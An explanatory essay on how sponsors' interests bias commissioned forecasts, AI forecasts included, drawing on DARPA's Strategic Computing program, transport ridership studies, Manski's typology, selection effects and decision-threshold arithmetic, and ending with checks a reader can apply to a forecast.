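# When AI forecasts are commissioned to justify budgets rather than inform decisions

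## What it means for a forecast to serve a budget

Some people commission forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) to help them choose what to do, while others have already chosen and want a forecast to help them get money, a law or a contract for it.

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was preparing to ask Congress to fund Strategic Computing, a ten-year program in machine intelligence. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted dates in the plan to help sell it, and he pressed Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, to supply them. Kahn agreed on condition that no author's name appear on the document. He then asked experts, most of them from the circle of researchers around DARPA, to predict where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough funding. The request for the first phase stayed at about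 $600 million, the same as in drafts written before the predictions, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002).

The proposed yearly budget did fall between drafts, from the $225 million Kahn suggested in 1982 to the $150 million at which the final plan levelled out. But the promises grew more specific over the same period, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the predictions determined the budget.

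### Four definitions

A forecast is a statement about a future event or quantity that can later be compared with what happened. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a structured prediction with probabilities attached. Many forecasts about AI would not meet that definition. DARPA gave its forecasts as dates on a time line, with a note warning readers not to treat the time line as a fixed schedule.

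The sponsor is whoever pays for, requests or publishes a forecast and gains or loses depending on its result. A forecast is decision-relevant if some of its possible results would lead its user to act differently. Its value of information is how much it improves the user's decision. An advocacy forecast is one that somebody produces or chooses to win support for a course of action they already prefer.

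One of DARPA's predictions fits both of the last two definitions. The experts expected that by 1993 expert systems, programs that apply large sets of hand-written rules, would run at five times real time, working through 100 seconds of events in 20. If they had written "three times" or "1996", Cooper would almost certainly still have asked Congress for the same money, so for him the prediction was advocacy. But a less optimistic prediction might have changed the vote of a member of Congress who was undecided about the program, so for that member it was decision-relevant. Whether a forecast can change a decision therefore depends on whose decision it is. Sponsors pay for advocacy forecasts to change other people's decisions, and the forecasts often do.

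### The forecaster with two jobs

Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, spent much of his career on transport forecasts. In *Ethics and Advocacy in Forecasting for Public Policy*, he wrote that the law and the public expect forecasters to clarify a choice between courses of action, but their bosses and clients expect documents supporting a course that politicians have already picked. So the forecaster has to argue for the project and present the argument as neutral analysis, which many find distressing. In *Playing the Rail Transit Forecasting Game*, the economist Lave (1991) quotes Wachs as knowing of at least five people who lost their jobs and were blacklisted for objecting to "revising" a forecast or telling newspapers about a distorted one.

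Bad forecasts often don't hurt the people who make them. *Political Aspects of Forecasting* (Wachs, 2009), a set of slides for a government workshop, explains why. If a forecast is meant to get a railway built, the passenger count comes too late to matter because the railway already exists, and nobody can check the forecast if the railway is never built. Forecasters for the Miami subway expected 202,000 riders a day, and 36,700 came. The consulting firm responsible later got the job of forecasting for the Los Angeles subway because of its "track record of success". Wachs suggested that success may have meant getting the project built.

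He also compared American highway and transit planners, who use the same forecasting models. Highway money is allocated by formula, while transit money depends on the discretion of officials or Congress, and cost overruns on highways are smaller and less frequent. Sponsors gain less from an optimistic forecast when a formula allocates the money, so the comparison suggests that motive matters. But the difference in overruns may also reflect the fact that a new subway is harder to build than another stretch of road.

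Brinkman (2003), in *The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters*, a dissertation that Wachs supervised, doubted that forecasters bend numbers because clients pay them to. Brinkman considered Wachs's cases too anecdotal to generalize from, and interviewed 29 forecasters in the United States and Canada. Those most likely to introduce bias were people who assumed that their work had little effect on policy. Some were disillusioned about this and some were comfortable with it, but both groups had stopped asking hard questions about their own numbers, and bias seems to have followed without anyone intending it. The sample was not random, as Brinkman acknowledged. A forecast that cannot change a decision is useless to its reader, and if Brinkman's finding holds, its maker also has less reason to get it right.

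### Manski's six kinds of unwarranted certainty

Economist Charles Manski's *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) starts from the premise that every conclusion comes from data plus assumptions. With the same data, an analyst can always get a stronger conclusion by making stronger assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less believable. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility.

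Clients push analysts toward strong claims. When Manski presented a method that produced ranges in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Budgets add pressure too. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) cites a 1960s warning by the economist Oskar Morgenstern that statistical agencies play down their doubts because Congress might cut their funding if they admitted them.

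Manski sorts the results into six types.

| Type | What happens | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People generally accept a prediction as true, though it may not be | In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of US laws, predicted that health care legislation would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range |
| Dueling certitudes | Analysts with different assumptions make contradictory predictions, each of them exact | A former CBO director predicted that the same legislation would raise deficits by $562 billion |
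| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst picks assumptions that lead to a conclusion chosen in advance | Milton Friedman argued for school vouchers in 1955 by placing the burden of proof on public schools, without evidence on either side |
| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst carries a finding into a new setting on assumptions that do not hold up | Regulators treat short drug trials on volunteers as a guide to results in ordinary patients |
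| Illogical certitude | An analyst draws a conclusion that does not follow | Some writers argued that if IQ is largely heritable, policy can do little about unequal achievement |
| Media overreach | Journalists report an analysis too early or exaggerate it | A newspaper turns a tentative estimate into a headline fact |

Two of these types recur in forecasts about AI. The first is conflating science and advocacy. An analyst normally sets the assumptions and finds out where they lead, whereas an advocate starts from the answer and looks for assumptions that produce it. In a talk reported in the National Academies' *Communicating Uncertainty*, Manski mentioned "model shopping", in which advocates look for a model that supports their view.

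Suppose a ministry has already announced that AI will raise national output by 5% within ten years, and hires a consultant to forecast the gain. (The figures here are invented, to show the arithmetic.) A rough model multiplies three numbers:

gain = share of work AI could do × share of that work where employers adopt it in time × saving on each task

If the evidence allows 20% to 40% for the share of work, 20% to 50% for adoption, and 10% to 25% for the saving, multiplying the lowest values gives a gain of 0.4%, and the middle values give about 1.8%. A consultant who starts from 5% has to take the top of every range. Each choice looks defensible alone, and a reader who questions them one at a time may not notice that the combination is very unlikely. Lave reports that a veteran transport forecaster called this "compound optimism".

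Wishful extrapolation requires only a hopeful reading of a real result, not a predetermined answer. An AI example from Strategic Computing is the Pilot's Associate, a set of expert systems that DARPA and the Air Force wanted to put in fighter cockpits. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Lockheed demonstrated a version in a cockpit simulator in March 1988. It handled a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. The Air Force was pleased and hoped to have a system ready for real aircraft within three years.

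That hope assumed that computers would get fast enough, and that software that coped in a simulator would also cope with the speed and confusion of combat. Computing did advance about as quickly as the planners had expected, but the simulator could offer little evidence about how the software would perform in combat. By about 1991 it was clear that the project would not be finished. Its failure doesn't prove that the combat assumption was to blame, but that assumption had less evidence behind it. Forecasters make the same leap today when they treat a model's score on a professional exam as a measure of how much of the profession's work it can do.

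### Interest, bias and error

Manski thinks analysts who overreach are assuming more than their data can support, not committing fraud. Keeping this in mind helps separate three questions that people tend to confuse: who wanted the forecast, whether it is biased, and whether it is wrong.

Interest is a fact about the sponsor, and a reader can find it on the day of publication by asking who paid for the forecast and who gains from it. Error is the forecast minus the outcome, so nobody knows it until the outcome arrives. Bias is a method's tendency to err in one direction, measured as the average error over many forecasts made in the same way. Lave contrasted economists' inflation forecasts, which are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with consultants' forecasts of rail ridership, which were always too high.

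A single miss is weak evidence of bias, but a long run of misses in the same direction is strong evidence. Wachs studied 35 American transit projects and found that forecasters had overestimated ridership in 33 of them. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 54 million tries. That rules out bad luck, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts were too high. The forecasters may have been sincerely optimistic, officials may have built only the projects with the highest forecasts (a selection effect), or the forecasters may have deliberately inflated the numbers. In *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge*, Flyvbjerg (2013) calls such deliberate distortion "strategic misrepresentation" and blames it for underestimated construction costs.

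Strategic Computing shows how loosely the three are connected. DARPA had an obvious interest in every prediction in its plan, yet the results were mixed. The Good Science Project judges that the forecasts of computing power held up. Work on speech recognition also went well, and by 1987 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a system that recognized 1,000 words in real time with over 90% accuracy. But the Pilot's Associate, meant for the cockpit, never flew a mission. A sponsor's interest is a good reason to check each forecast separately, but it doesn't show whether any of them is wrong.

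### Why the problem is common in AI

Much of the argument about AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Unlike transport planners, who know what a passenger is, AI forecasters do not agree on what would count as AGI. One may mean a system that passes expert exams, and another a system that can do most paid office work at a lower cost than a person. Their dates can differ by years even if they agree about the technology, and a sponsor can pick whichever definition suits the budget.

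The outcomes are also far off, so a sponsor can use a forecast for 2035 to win an appropriation or close an investment round long before anyone can check it. This is the Miami problem on a longer timescale. The best evidence about the next few years is held by the AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They see the results of their newest systems before outsiders do, and they are also among the sponsors with the most to gain or lose. The sums are far larger than in 1983, and most of the money is more like transit money than highway money, because investors and legislators give it at their discretion to people who persuade them.

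A reader with an AI forecast in hand can run the checks in this order:

1. Ask whether any plausible answer would have led the user to act differently. If none would, the number cannot guide the decision, however careful the work behind it.
2. Work out what kind of document it is, since the weak point differs. In a defence threat estimate, an official forecast of what a rival's forces or technology will be able to do, start with the evidence about the rival. In a government commission or technology assessment, start with the question the officials set. In a company's statement to investors, look at the definitions and the deadlines, and in a paper for lawmakers or donors, at who funds the authors and what they want done.
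3. Look up how the maker's earlier forecasts turned out, and correct the new one by the size and direction of the old errors.
4. If the answer still matters and the forecast still cannot be trusted, commission a new one, and settle beforehand which results would change the decision.

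## How a sponsor's interest gets into the number

Forecasts can repeatedly miss in the same direction, as Wachs found with transit forecasts, for three reasons. Suppose a ministry wants money for an AI program and hires a consultant to forecast how much AI will add to national output. The evidence supports 10%, but the ministry publishes 15%. The consultant may have estimated 10% and written 15% because the ministry needed it, which is strategic misrepresentation. The consultant may believe in the program and have sincerely estimated 15%, which is optimism bias. Or the ministry may have collected several honest forecasts and published the highest, which is a selection effect.

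The published report looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman argued that executives make rosy forecasts because they are sincerely overoptimistic. Flyvbjerg replied in *Delusions of Success* (2013) that sincere optimists will accept a correction based on the record of similar projects because they want to get the forecast right, while people who falsify their numbers under pressure will resist it. Selection needs a different remedy, because no individual forecaster has done anything wrong.

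### Why Flyvbjerg infers deception

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) compares forecast with actual traffic in 210 projects, 27 rail and 183 road, which were spread across 14 countries and together cost about $59 billion. For each project, the researchers used traffic in the first year and the forecast that officials had when they decided to build, or the nearest one available.

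On average, rail projects carried 51% fewer passengers than forecast, which means the forecasts were about 106% too high, or roughly double the actual count. That average leaves out two German projects that the team treated as statistical outliers. With them included, the overestimate is 65%. Half of the road forecasts missed by more than 20%, but in both directions, and traffic was 9.5% higher than forecast on average.

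Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2013) argues mainly by elimination that the forecasts are deceptive. Faulty data and models should produce errors in both directions, and the errors should shrink as methods improve. Errors in rail forecasts were nearly all in one direction and had not shrunk over 30 years. Optimism bias would also produce errors in one direction, but Flyvbjerg finds it hard to believe that a whole profession, whose members review each other's work, would fool itself for decades. The remaining explanation is that people deliberately skew forecasts to get projects approved.

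Flyvbjerg's team also collected explanations for the misses in 234 projects, some from project managers and some from researchers. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation for rail projects, but it was not among the main ones for roads. In British interviews that Flyvbjerg reports, a local transport planner said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." The planner said it is hard to pass the message on because politicians know that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

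The testimony is better evidence than the argument by elimination. It shows that some planners had a more accurate number and kept quiet about it, although it can't show how many did. The argument by elimination assumes that forecasters learn from their mistakes, but people who face no consequences for an error, like the firm behind the Miami subway forecast, can keep making it in good faith. It also assumes a complete list of explanations, and Flyvbjerg's list left out selection.

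### Five honest forecasts, one published

Give the ministry five consultants instead of one. (The figures are again invented.) All five are honest and competent, and their forecasts fall around 10% with a standard deviation of 4 points, so about two-thirds of such forecasts lie between 6% and 14%. The ministry publishes only the highest. Statisticians know how far the highest of five draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean on average: 1.163 standard deviations. So

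expected published figure = 10 + 4 × 1.163 ≈ 14.7%

If a ministry commissions forecasts from five consultants working independently, each equally likely to come in above or below 10%, and publishes the highest, the published figure will be above 10% about 31 times out of 32. The more forecasts the ministry can choose from, the higher the published figure tends to be. An auditor who checked the published forecast line by line would find nothing dishonest in it.

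| Honest forecasts the sponsor holds | Average published figure if only the highest appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 12.3% |
| 5 | 14.7% |
| 10 | 16.2% |
| 20 | 17.5% |

The effect depends on how much the forecasters disagree. If the five consultants use much of the same data, so that half the variance in their forecasts is common to all of them, the expected figure drops to about 13.3%. AI forecasters disagree widely, so a sponsor can choose from a wide range of forecasts.

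Instead of paying for five reports and using one, a sponsor can hire a consultant whose past forecasts ran high. This wouldn't require any forecaster to be dishonest. Streetsblog NYC's *The Great Traffic Projection Swindle* (2014) quotes a critic who said that companies raising money for private toll roads "shop for the forecasting they want". Streetsblog is an advocacy outlet that takes a side in arguments about roads, and the quotation is an accusation, not a measurement.

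Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that the same thing happens when officials choose between projects. Let X be a project's true payoff and Y the forecast of it. Assume that forecasts are right on average across all the projects anyone proposes, so that E(Y − X) = 0, and that a project is more likely to go ahead if its forecast is higher. Then among the projects that do go ahead, the average error is positive:

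E(Y − X | chosen) > 0

A project can be approved because it is good or because its forecast happened to be too high, so approved projects include a disproportionate share of overestimates. Projects whose forecasts were too low are more likely to be rejected, and those errors go undiscovered because rejected projects are never built. This happens whenever the forecast has some influence on the decision, even if it doesn't settle it.

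They also proved that a higher bar makes the bias larger. If a funder reacts to disappointing projects by demanding higher forecasts, the projects it then approves will therefore fall even further short of their forecasts. The funder will still do better than choosing at random, because the chosen projects are better on average.

Eliasson and Fosgerau used a simulation to see how large the bias could be, based on 461 road and rail proposals for Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects that then looked best. The chosen projects' benefits were overestimated by about 15% when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by about 30% when it was 50%.

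That is enough to reproduce the average cost overruns in most published studies, which range from zero to 50%, but it falls well short of the 106% in Flyvbjerg's rail sample. Selection could produce an overrun that large only with noisier forecasts or tougher competition, though the bias rises quickly once officials approve fewer than one proposal in ten. Selection alone probably doesn't explain the rail forecasts, but one-sided errors alone don't prove that anyone lied. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception happens, and say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument rather than his conclusion.

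### What could tell the routes apart

Rail promoters compete harder for funds than road builders do, which gives them more reason to deceive but also strengthens the selection effect. The causes of error are also hard to separate for toll roads. According to a review by BITRE (2019), the Australian government's transport research bureau, traffic on toll roads averaged 0.76 of the forecast, against 0.96 on toll-free roads. Investors have to believe a toll-road forecast before they put money in, which creates a motive to inflate it. Companies also bid against each other for toll roads, so even if every forecast is honest, the bidder with the highest one can afford to offer the most. And the standard traffic models, which planners designed for free roads, handle tolls badly.

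Eliasson and Fosgerau offer a test that needs only data on finished projects. If selection is at work and forecast errors add to the true payoff, overestimates should be largest for the projects that turned out worst, because a poor project would be approved only if its forecast happened to be too high. But a promoter with a poor project also has to exaggerate more. The test could therefore provide evidence against selection, but finding this pattern would not rule out lying.

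Forecasts for rejected projects would be more informative. If these ran high too, selection could not be the reason. Transport researchers can't check them, because a line that nobody built has no passengers to count. But anyone who obtains unpublished AI forecasts can grade them alongside the published one, because whether AI passes a given test by 2028 doesn't depend on whether a sponsor published the forecast.

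Following projects from an early stage gives partial evidence of whether promoters understate costs. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, tracked 292 Swedish investments from the time they entered the national plan, which few of them left. Estimated costs rose by 28% on average between early and late planning, but by only about 7% between the go-ahead and completion. A minority of projects with very large increases drove the average, and the most common change was close to zero. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a general habit of understating costs, although a few promoters could have understated theirs a lot. Eliasson attributes the overruns mainly to officials treating the early decision as final, which also gives promoters a reason to keep the first estimate low.

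The clearest evidence of strategic misrepresentation is a private forecast that differs from the published one, which a sincere optimist would not have. Anyone who knowingly distorts a forecast must have had an undistorted version, if only in a draft or an email. Lawsuits can bring such documents out, but they often end before that happens. In Brisbane, a receiver sued the engineering firm Arup over its forecast for a tunnel that attracted a quarter of the predicted traffic. ENR's *Arup Settles $1.7B Australia Toll Road Revenue Forecast Suit* reports that the firm settled and would not disclose the terms. Investors in another Brisbane tunnel, Clem7, were due to share $121 million from its owner and its forecaster, AECOM, neither of which admitted liability, according to Local Transport Today's *AECOM offers settlement to investors in Oz toll road flop* (2016). The settlements leave open whether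 the forecasters believed their numbers.

Inspecting the models provides another kind of evidence. In 2003 the US Federal Transit Administration, which helps pay for new rail lines, gave local agencies a program called Summit to calculate travel time savings. As a by-product, Summit printed detailed reports on the ridership forecasts, and forecasters discovered errors they had been repeating from project to project. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit*, which draws on interviews with 13 transit professionals, reports an average overestimate of 65% for ten projects of the 1980s and 48% for 15 that opened between 2008 and 2011. Four of the later 15 exceeded their forecasts.

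A larger sample shows a bigger improvement in forecast accuracy. *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 164 American transit projects. Ridership fell about 52% short of forecasts made before 2000 and about 22% short of later ones. Flyvbjerg's argument by elimination relied on forecasts not improving over time, but in the United States they have.

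Some of the old bias was probably unintentional, because a program that exposed mistakes in planners' models would have taught them little if they had known the true numbers all along. But incentives had also changed. The Federal Transit Administration's *Contractor Performance Assessment Report* (2007) notes that Congress had made the reliability of forecasts part of a project's rating, which gave anyone who had been deliberately skewing forecasts a new reason to stop.

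The interviews show a habit somewhere between hope and deceit. When a model's forecast would disappoint the client, the forecaster looks for a mistake and often finds one. When the forecast is surprisingly high, the forecaster may accept it as good news. Each correction is genuine, but they all raise the forecast. Suppose the ministry's consultant reruns the model once whenever the result is below 10% and keeps the second result. If the second run is an independent draw from the same distribution, the average rises from 10% to about 11.6%. A reader can spot this habit when the revision history shows that every fix raised the number.

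### When bending a number pays

A forecaster who biases a number risks getting caught, so readers can look for bias where that risk is small. *Biased Forecasts and Voting* (Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow, 2024) models the choice of whether to bias a forecast around a referendum like the 2016 British vote on leaving the European Union.

In the model, voters choose between Remain and Leave, each of which would turn out either well or badly for the economy. A forecaster knows how each would turn out and publishes a forecast for both. Voters take the forecasts at face value but also have their own leanings. The forecaster gains an amount ρ if Remain wins, and also values their reputation, measured as the probability the market assigns to the forecaster being honest. After the vote, the market compares the forecast for the winning option with what happened, but never learns whether the forecast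 for the losing option was right.

In one of their numerical examples, the forecaster starts with a reputation of 0.95. If both options would turn out well, exaggerating the harm from Leave raises Remain's chance of winning from 85% to 90%, which is worth 0.05 × ρ to the forecaster. The lie comes to light only if Leave wins, a 10% chance, and the forecaster then loses the whole reputation. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the lie is worthwhile when ρ is above 1.9. Exaggerating the benefits of Remain would come to light whenever Remain won, which is most of the time, so that lie is worthwhile only when ρ is above 15.4.

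The model yields three predictions:

- Forecasters with a stake will bend the forecast for the option that is less likely to happen and whose effects are more uncertain.
- They will bend it more when they have more influence on voters.
- After the vote they will stick to the bent forecast for a while, because a sudden change would give them away, and then drift back.

To test these predictions, the economists used a monthly survey in which the British Treasury publishes growth forecasts under each forecaster's name. Their sample had 44 forecasters, and they compared the banks, which stood to lose from Leave, with the others. The two groups had made similar forecasts before the government announced the referendum, and their forecasts for Remain did not differ significantly. For Leave, the banks' forecasts of 2017 growth were 0.73 percentage points lower than the others'. Banks that the press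 had quoted more often in 2015 forecast growth a further 0.4 points lower. By the end of 2016 the gap had nearly disappeared.

Before the vote, the survey collected forecasts only for the outcome each forecaster thought most likely, so almost no individual forecasts for Leave exist from that period. Bizzotto and colleagues instead used Leave forecasts from July, days after the result. They justify this partly with their model's prediction that forecasters stick to their numbers, which relies on the theory they are testing. A separate anonymous survey provides independent support, since its average forecast for Leave was the same in June as in July.

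Banks might also have been sincerely more pessimistic, since they had the most to fear, but they were no more pessimistic than other forecasters after the 2001 attacks or at the start of the 2008 financial crisis. Sincere pessimism explains the link with press coverage even less well, unless the most quoted banks were also the most exposed.

But interest accounts for only part of the error. The average forecast for growth after a Leave vote was about 0.5%, and the economy grew by 1.8% or 1.9% in 2017. The gap between the groups was 0.73 points, so the forecasters without a stake can't have averaged much more than 1.2%. They were too pessimistic by more than half a point, with no obvious reason to be.

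AI forecasts need the most scrutiny where they describe the option the sponsor opposes. A lobbyist may predict disaster if a law fails, or that a rival will take the lead if Congress refuses the money. If the lobbying works, those conditions never occur and the prediction can't be tested.

### Tracing where a forecast came from

Each route leaves traces outside the published report. These questions, in order, will turn up most of them.

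1. **Who requested the work?** Check the contract notice, the acknowledgments and the funding statement, and treat a missing name as a finding, as with the unsigned predictions in DARPA's plan. Then write down which way the sponsor would want the number to err, before looking at the number. It isn't always up. Geurts (2000), in *Rationale for choosing a less accurate forecast*, points out that officials who forecast tax revenue tend to guess low, because a deficit brings them more criticism than a surplus, and that sales managers like low forecasts because they are easier to beat.

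2. **Who chose the question?** Compare the original terms of reference with the final report, and note any change in the definition, the end date or the alternative. "How much will AI add to output?" and "How much will this program add?" have very different answers, and a sponsor who funded the program may prefer to publish the answer to the first. If the sponsor set the question and an independent team answered it, the team's honesty says little about whether the question was fair.

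3. **Who could veto publication?** Find out who owns the report, who saw drafts and who could ask for changes. Geurts describes the ordinary version of this, in which a boss who dislikes a forecast tells the forecaster to change it, or a company adopts the forecast that its most powerful manager favors. Where the client had a veto, assume that the published forecast is one of several, even if no others have surfaced.

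4. **What was left unpublished?** Ask for drafts, other scenarios, earlier editions and reports from other contractors. Freedom of information laws can get some of these out of public bodies, but rarely out of companies. A draft with a different number calls for an explanation of what changed. If the drafts show no change but there are sibling reports, count them, because the size of the selection effect depends on the count. Geurts suggests that a forecaster under pressure hand over an optimistic, a pessimistic and a most likely forecast and let managers choose. That may ease the forecaster's conscience, but if the managers publish only their favorite, they have created a selection effect. Readers need all three.

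5. **When did it appear?** Put the publication date next to the nearest vote, budget or funding round. The Treasury, part of a government that was campaigning for Remain, published its forecast that leaving would cut GDP by 3.6% to 6% within two years on May 23, 2016, a month before the referendum. Bizzotto and colleagues found that people surveyed in the following five days had become more likely to say they understood the issues and would vote than people surveyed just before. Timing alone proves little, since a forecast meant to inform voters has to come out before they vote, and the same goes for official estimates during an election, such as those in the American argument over a "missile gap" in 1960. A forecast in a regular monthly series deserves less suspicion on this point than a one-off. Check as well whether the forecaster went on updating the number once the decision was made,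 and how quickly it moved.

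## First check: whether any answer would change the decision

Tracing where a forecast came from takes time, and a reader who would do the same thing whatever the number turned out to be has no use for the result. Finding out whether that is the case takes a few minutes and no expertise in AI:

1. Name the decision and the person or body that takes it. "AI policy" is too vague. "Whether the energy minister pays for grid protection in next year's budget" is specific enough.
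2. List the options, including doing nothing and waiting a year.
3. Find the decision threshold, the probability at which that person would switch from one option to another.
4. Ask whether the plausible answers fall on both sides of the threshold. If they all fall on one side, the forecast can't guide this decision, though it may guide somebody else's.

### The threshold in numbers

Suppose the minister can spend $100 million to protect the power grid from an AI-assisted attack that would otherwise cost the country $1 billion. (The figures are invented.) The protection costs $100 million whether or not the attack comes. Without it, the expected loss is the chance of an attack, p, times $1 billion. So paying makes sense when

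p × $1 billion > $100 million

and the threshold is 100 million ÷ 1 billion = 10%.

| Chance of an attack | Expected loss without protection | Cost of protection | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $100 million | Don't pay |
| 10% | $100 million | $100 million | No difference |
| 20% | $200 million | $100 million | Pay |
| 60% | $600 million | $100 million | Pay |

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a Google DeepMind weather model, credits it to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

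If every credible forecast of the attack lies between 20% and 60%, the minister should pay at either end of the range. A team might spend a year on excellent research that narrows the range to between 35% and 40%, but its forecast would not change the decision. However, the range has to cover what a new study could find, not only what sponsors have published. If all the published forecasts come from companies that sell grid protection, someone may have made an honest forecast of 5% that was never published.

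Now suppose the true chance is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, and a study could tell the minister which.

- Without the study, the minister has to act on the average, 15%. That is above the threshold, so the minister pays $100 million.
- If the study finds 5%, the minister doesn't pay, and the expected loss is 5% × $1 billion = $50 million.
- If the study finds 25%, the minister pays $100 million, as before.
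- The two findings are equally likely, so the average cost with the study is (50 + 100) ÷ 2 = $75 million.

The value of information is $100 million − $75 million = $25 million, so the minister shouldn't pay more than that for the study.

Real studies make mistakes, which quickly reduces their value. If the study picks the right figure only 80% of the time, a finding of 5% means the chance is really 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. That is just below the threshold, so the study is worth only $5 million. At 75% accuracy, a finding of 5% means the chance is exactly 10%, and the study is worth nothing.

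A biased consultant can be worth more than an unbiased one who is right equally often. A consultant who sells grid protection might always report 25% when that is the truth, but also report 25% half the time when the truth is 5%. This consultant is right 75% of the time. But they report 5% only when it is true, so after such a report the minister can safely save the money. The consultant's report is worth $12.5 million, while an unbiased study with the same accuracy is worth nothing. A consultant who reports 25% in every case is also worth nothing, so the value of an interested forecaster depends on whether they ever give the unwelcome answer.

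Users have different thresholds, so the same forecast can be useless to one and valuable to another. A small firm that would pay $400,000 to avoid a $1 million loss has a threshold of 40%, in the middle of the range that did not help the minister. Weather forecasters account for this by grading a forecast for many users at once. *Decisions, decisions*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, plots a forecast's value against the user's ratio of cost to loss. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a score below 0 means the user would do better relying on the usual climate. The centre's ensemble, a set of many runs that yields probabilities, beat its single high-resolution forecast at every ratio. The grid example shows why. If the chance of an attack is 15%, a forecaster who gives only the most likely outcome will predict no attack, and the minister will wrongly keep the money.

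The threshold also depends on how well the protection works. If it prevented only a quarter of the loss, it would save $250 million, and the threshold would rise to 40%. The minister might then learn more from a study of the protection than from another forecast of the attack.

### Why a date for AGI often fails the test

A forecast such as "AGI by 2033" is rarely tied to a decision. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, goes furthest, arguing that a company's declaration that it had built AGI, under any definition, would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety, because AGI marks no sudden change in AI's effects on the world.

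People who expect a sudden change disagree with that premise, but some of them share the complaint about the term. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, recommends naming the milestone that would trigger the change and explaining why it would. One of her examples is fully automated AI research, which could let AI systems speed up their own improvement. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord picks the point where AI changes civilization dramatically, for instance by doubling the global rate of technological progress, because that point matters most for planning. When a reader commented under *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum that such milestones were hard to measure, Ord agreed, but replied that he had found no crisp definitions that would serve the same purpose, which was to estimate by when a person's work on AI must have had its effect.

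A headline date also leaves out the probability that the decision depends on. Suppose a ministry is considering a $100 million training program that will pay back $250 million if people still do the work in 2036, and nothing if AI has taken it over. The program is worth funding if the chance that people still do the work is above 40%, so the ministry needs to know the chance that AI will do this particular work, at a competitive price, by 2036. "AGI by 2033" could be consistent with almost any value of that chance. Two forecasters can agree on a median date of 2035 while one puts the chance by 2030 at 10% and the other at 35%, a difference that would matter a great deal to a program due to finish in 2030.

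People do act on headline dates, though, sometimes unwisely. *Enough about AI timelines*, an essay on the same forum, describes people who abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turn out to be worse. They change their decisions without checking whether the new date crosses any threshold.

### Conditional forecasts

Philanthropic funders have the same problem. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) asked for "action-guiding" forecasts in its *Request for Proposals*. As an example of a forecast that falls short, it described a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%. The election matters, but the change has no clear policy implications for most people. It said a more relevant forecast would estimate emissions if a government introduces a carbon tax at a given rate.

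The carbon tax example is a conditional forecast. A funder usually asks how likely Y is by date Z if it funds X, and how likely Y is by the same date if it doesn't. The minister could ask how likely a successful attack on the grid is by the end of 2030 with the protection and without it, and could write both questions into a consultant's contract. The protection is worth buying if the two answers differ by more than 10 percentage points. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, describes the same idea for grants. The grant maker lists the options, such as no funding, partial funding and full funding, and the tool estimates how much each would change the outcome. This description comes from the vendor, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how accurate the estimates are.

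In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) applied the method to a question that governments face. It asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against misuse and the law required gene-synthesis firms to screen customers and orders.

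A policymaker can use those last two figures to estimate what the safeguards are worth. The safeguards cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, and 0.85% of 100,000 deaths is 850 expected deaths a year. If a government values preventing a death at $10 million, the safeguards are worth up to $8.5 billion a year in that scenario. This is rough, because the 100,000 deaths are a minimum and the difference between two medians need not equal the median expert's estimate of the difference, but a legislator can dispute each step.

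The median expert in the study also expected the risk to reach 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants thought that would not happen until after 2030, but when the institute and the research group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the team by April 2025. The experts were wrong about the date, but their conditional estimate was still usable and now applied.

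Conditional forecasts have weaknesses too. A country may be more likely to pass a strict screening law after a frightening near miss, so years with the law may look more dangerous than years without it, even if the law helps. The forecaster therefore has to compare funding and not funding from the same starting point. Only one of the two futures happens, so nobody can score the forecast for the other, and a sponsor has the same room to exaggerate it that the banks had over Brexit.

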